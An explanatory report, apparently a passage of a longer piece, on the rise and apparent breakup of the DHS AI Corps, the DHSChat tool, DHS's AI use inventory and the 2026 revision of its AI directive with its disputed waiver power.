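EO 14409 gives the government more to do than the Framework did. Gold Eagle processes actual flaws, and the model arrangement can give officials early access to new systems. The power company could then get an earlier warning about a flaw in its software, or be better prepared for attackers who use a new model.

But the order would not help the company find out whether its AI system misjudges demand during a heat wave, or decide who should have tested for that. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order does not address AI governance outside cybersecurity. The order therefore leaves out most of the Framework's third kind of risk, design and implementation failures, along with the Framework's advice on discrimination and civil rights.

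## Did the AI Corps survive?

The AI Corps probably did not survive as a team. It had about 50 members when Mayorkas left office and had apparently broken up by March 2026, with its remaining staff working elsewhere in DHS. The department has not announced this. DHS's use of AI grew quickly over the same period, so the fate of the Corps is a poor guide to AI at the department as a whole.

### How DHS built the team

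DHS used direct-hire authority to fill the 50 places, which lets an agency appoint qualified candidates without the usual scoring and ranking. Mayorkas said that flexible hiring helped DHS compete with private employers, according to Axios' *DHS hires first 10 AI Corps members*. About 3,000 people had applied by April 2024. More than 14,000 eventually did, many of them from companies like Meta and Google, and fewer than one in 250 got a place.

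DHS announced the first 10 members of the AI Corps in June 2024 (DHS, 2024). They included a former head of a YouTube team working on election misinformation, a founder of healthcare startups and a director from the Pentagon's AI office. At least six of the 10 already had some federal experience. Michael Boyce, the first director, had contributed to Biden's AI order, according to *DHS Launches AI Corps with First 10 Expert Hires* (Werner, 2024).

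FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order* reported that DHS had hired 31 people for the AI Corps by the end of October 2024. By January 2025 it had hired about 50. FedScoop later described the Corps at its height as "comprising 50 positions". Some of those positions may have been vacant, so peak staffing could have been slightly lower.

### What the Corps did

DHS modeled the Corps on the US Digital Service, a White House team of technologists that helped federal agencies with their projects. DHS planned for the Corps to work on areas including fentanyl trafficking, online child abuse, immigration services and cybersecurity.

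Its best-known product is DHSChat, an internal chatbot that DHS launched on December 17, 2024. DHS already let employees use commercial tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, but only with public information, which ruled out much of their daily work. DHSChat could handle non-public material, so staff could use it to summarize internal documents or draft reports. DHS initially opened it to roughly 19,000 headquarters employees and selected users in 10 of its agencies, according to *DHS’s Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (Boyce, 2024).

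The Corps helped build DHSChat, and Nextgov/FCW's *Homeland Security CTO announces departure* (2025) credits David Larrimore, the department's chief technology officer, with leading its development. He had also helped create the Corps and ran a team of about 150 employees and contractors.

It is harder to tell how much the Corps contributed to the three generative AI pilots that DHS ran in 2024. FedScoop reported the results alongside the Corps' hiring figures but did not credit the team with the work. DHS called all three tests successful, though the findings were modest:

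- US Citizenship and Immigration Services tried AI-assisted training for immigration officers. The officers reviewed it well, and the agency planned to keep assessing it.
- Homeland Security Investigations, which investigates cross-border crime, tried open-source models as an aid to its investigators. It said it would go on testing and improving them.
- The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) tried a language model that helped draft local plans for reducing damage from disasters. It concluded that users first needed to understand AI better, and that it should get feedback from the communities concerned.

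None of these reported findings measures accuracy or time saved, and FEMA's is closer to a reason for waiting than a result.

### How the team came apart

The Corps lost its senior backers within about four months. Eric Hysen, the chief information officer and chief AI officer, who had announced the first hires with Mayorkas, left in January 2025. On April 3, Federal News Network published a report listed by George Mason University under the headline "DHS plans to slash HQ workforce, including AI experts". Nextgov/FCW later cited it as reporting that DHS was looking to cut the Corps.

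Days after that report, Noem offered employees across the department deferred resignation, early retirement or a buyout. They had until April 14 to choose, according to Axios' *Noem pushes voluntary DHS exits, per email* (2025). Deferred resignation meant a short period of paid leave before departure. The buyout was worth $25,000 or the employee's severance pay, whichever was lower.

Boyce left that month. He said that some members had resigned or taken the deferred resignation offer, and that nobody had been fired while he was there. If so, the Corps had begun to shrink through voluntary departures before any layoffs. Members may have been fired after he left, and the reported plan to cut the team may have influenced those who chose to leave.

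Larrimore's last day was April 25. Chris Kraft, his deputy for AI, had helped run the Corps. Kraft served as acting chief technology officer before moving to the Secret Service, another DHS agency, where he became permanent chief information officer in December 2025. By then all the leaders publicly associated with the Corps had left DHS headquarters.

### Did DHS disband it?

The main source for the claim that the Corps no longer exists is one sentence in a March 2026 FedScoop article. *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group* says reports "suggest" the team disbanded and its remaining members were reassigned, but it does not identify those reports. DHS did not answer FedScoop's questions about the Corps.

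The April 2025 report only partly fits the description, because it concerned a plan to cut staff, and agencies do not always carry out such plans. No earlier public report seems to establish when the team disbanded or where its members went.

In the same article, Kraft said the new Secret Service group would be "similar to what we had with that DHS headquarters team". The past tense is some evidence that the Corps had gone, since Kraft had led it and still worked within DHS, so he was in a position to know. But he may have used the past tense only because he had left headquarters himself.

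Later accounts add less evidence than they seem to. In March 2026, Werner updated his 2024 article for the AI auditing firm BABL AI to say the Corps had "effectively been disbanded as a centralized unit". The update cites no source of its own and repeats FedScoop's points about reassigned members, the new Secret Service group and the loss of 12,000 DHS workers since the start of 2026. It probably just restates FedScoop's report more confidently.

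Changes elsewhere in the technology office make a breakup more plausible. DHS lost more than 800 IT managers in 14 months, according to federal personnel data cited by FedScoop. FedScoop's *DHS CISO, deputy CISO exit amid reported IT leadership overhaul* cited two former officials who said that Antoine McCord, chief information officer from March 2025, was moving headquarters staff into top technology jobs at individual agencies. The officials were talking about senior posts, but sending AI specialists to the agencies would have followed the same pattern.

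McCord also reorganized the office. *DHS CIO Antoine McCord to exit agency* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that DHS confirmed the reorganization in June 2026 but did not respond to repeated requests for details. The reorganization could have determined what happened to the rest of the Corps, or the team could have already been gone for months.

The lack of an announcement is not good evidence that the Corps survived. Mayorkas founded the Board through a Federal Register notice and Noem ended it with another, but the Corps was a group of employees, and managers could break it up by giving them other work. Most likely, resignations shrank the team during 2025 and DHS reassigned the rest, but there is no public count of how many of the 50 still work there.

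### The Secret Service's smaller version

Kraft began recruiting for a similar team at the Secret Service in late February 2026. He planned to start with 10 members, who would move between projects and help the agency's IT teams. Their work would include improving existing tools and expanding the use of AI to identify counterfeit money.

He argued that a team inside one agency would be "much closer to the mission" than an outside group from headquarters. It could learn how agents protect people or investigate financial crime, and it would work more easily with each part of the organization. He also told Nextgov/FCW, in *Secret Service is embedding AI experts across the agency*, that he saw value in having experts on the federal payroll instead of only contracting for them.

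The disadvantage is that 10 people working at the Secret Service don't help other agencies, such as FEMA. A central team can use what it learns at one agency to help the next, and can support agencies that would struggle to recruit their own specialists. Kraft hoped to make up for some of this by sharing information with technology chiefs elsewhere in DHS. He still called the Corps "a great model".

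The group was still hiring in April 2026. There has been no public sign since then that Kraft filled any of the 10 positions.

### What happened to DHSChat?

DHSChat continued to spread after Boyce and Larrimore left. In June 2025 it became available to everyone in the Coast Guard (Murray, 2025, *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*). At the same time, a new DHS policy stopped Coast Guard members from using commercial tools like ChatGPT for work. They could instead use DHSChat or two other government chatbots, CamoGPT and NIPRGPT.

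That reversed part of Mayorkas's approach, which had allowed both kinds of tool, but it gave staff more reason to use DHSChat, which the Corps had helped build. It is unclear how many people use DHSChat now.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has meanwhile been developing its own platform, STELLA, to give its developers secure access to language models and a place to test new uses. ICE expected a first release in summer 2026. In September it said it was still deciding on the design and models (Wilkinson, 2026, *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development*).

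### What DHS uses AI for

Federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. DHS released its 2025 inventory on January 28, 2026, and it contained 238 uses. Law enforcement was the most common purpose, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), whose figures give this breakdown:

| Part of DHS | All listed uses | Law enforcement uses |
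|---|---|---|
| Customs and Border Protection (CBP) | 83 | 49 |
| ICE | 51 | 29 |
| Rest of the department | 104 | 8 |
| Total | 238 | 86 |

These uses include facial recognition, searching seized phones, sorting tips from the public and analyzing social media. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* counted just over 200 active uses, nearly 37% more than in July 2025. Uses that DHS had retired probably account for most of the difference from 238.

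Much of the growth came from ICE, which added 25 uses in that time. Three are products from the software company Palantir, including a tool that extracts information from records for deportation officers. A resume-screening tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. DHS could evidently add AI quickly without a large central team, in part by buying it.

DHS had more trouble documenting the risks. The White House budget office requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses of AI, where the output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before launch, an impact assessment and a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply or safely stop using the system. In January 2026, ICE had not completed an impact assessment for Mobile Fortify, a face and fingerprint app that its agents had been using since May 2025.

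FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reported that DHS filled in most of the missing information in July, more than three months late. By then, DHS had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages. It had retired four uses since January, including the resume screener and ICE's "Hurricane Score", which rated how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending.

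Some of the July changes reduced what the public could see. CBP reclassified a mobile identity tool for travelers as not high-impact without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguards it had listed. ICE moved a license plate reader back to "pilot" status, which carries lighter requirements, and also removed its safeguard entries. In October, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that DHS and ICE had fallen short of even the Trump administration's own minimal transparency standards.

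DHS had similar problems before the Corps broke up, so the loss of the team may not explain these gaps. In February 2025 the department's inspector general found that DHS had initially left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting, including ICE's facial recognition system. The Corps was also hired mainly to help agencies use AI, and nothing shows that its members were responsible for the inventory.

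### The rules that outlasted the team

DHS's main internal AI rule, Directive 139-08, has lasted better than the Corps. The earlier version's file name is dated January 16, 2025, four days before Trump took office. A revised version took effect in September 2026. It keeps most of the original's scope and content, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). For example, it still prohibits improper large-scale surveillance and tracking of individuals.

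The revision removed or edited language on equity, underserved communities and the environment. The chief privacy officer no longer has to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, only that it complies with them. DHS must also share its AI code and models across government and publish code as open source. The open-source requirement is only partly new, since DHS had already adopted a "default to open" approach to AI code in 2024.

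Werner also mentions DHS governance requirements from September 2025 on centralized AI gateways and data tracking, but cites no source for them.

The most disputed addition to the directive lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the prohibitions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a waiver needs no independent review or notice to Congress and never expires. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center thought any competent official could write a justification that meets that condition.

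In September 2026, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people and flag possible crime or fraud in advance. ICE told Wilkinson that it would check any AI used under the contract against the directive. No waiver from the chief AI officer has been publicly reported so far, though the officer would not have to announce one.
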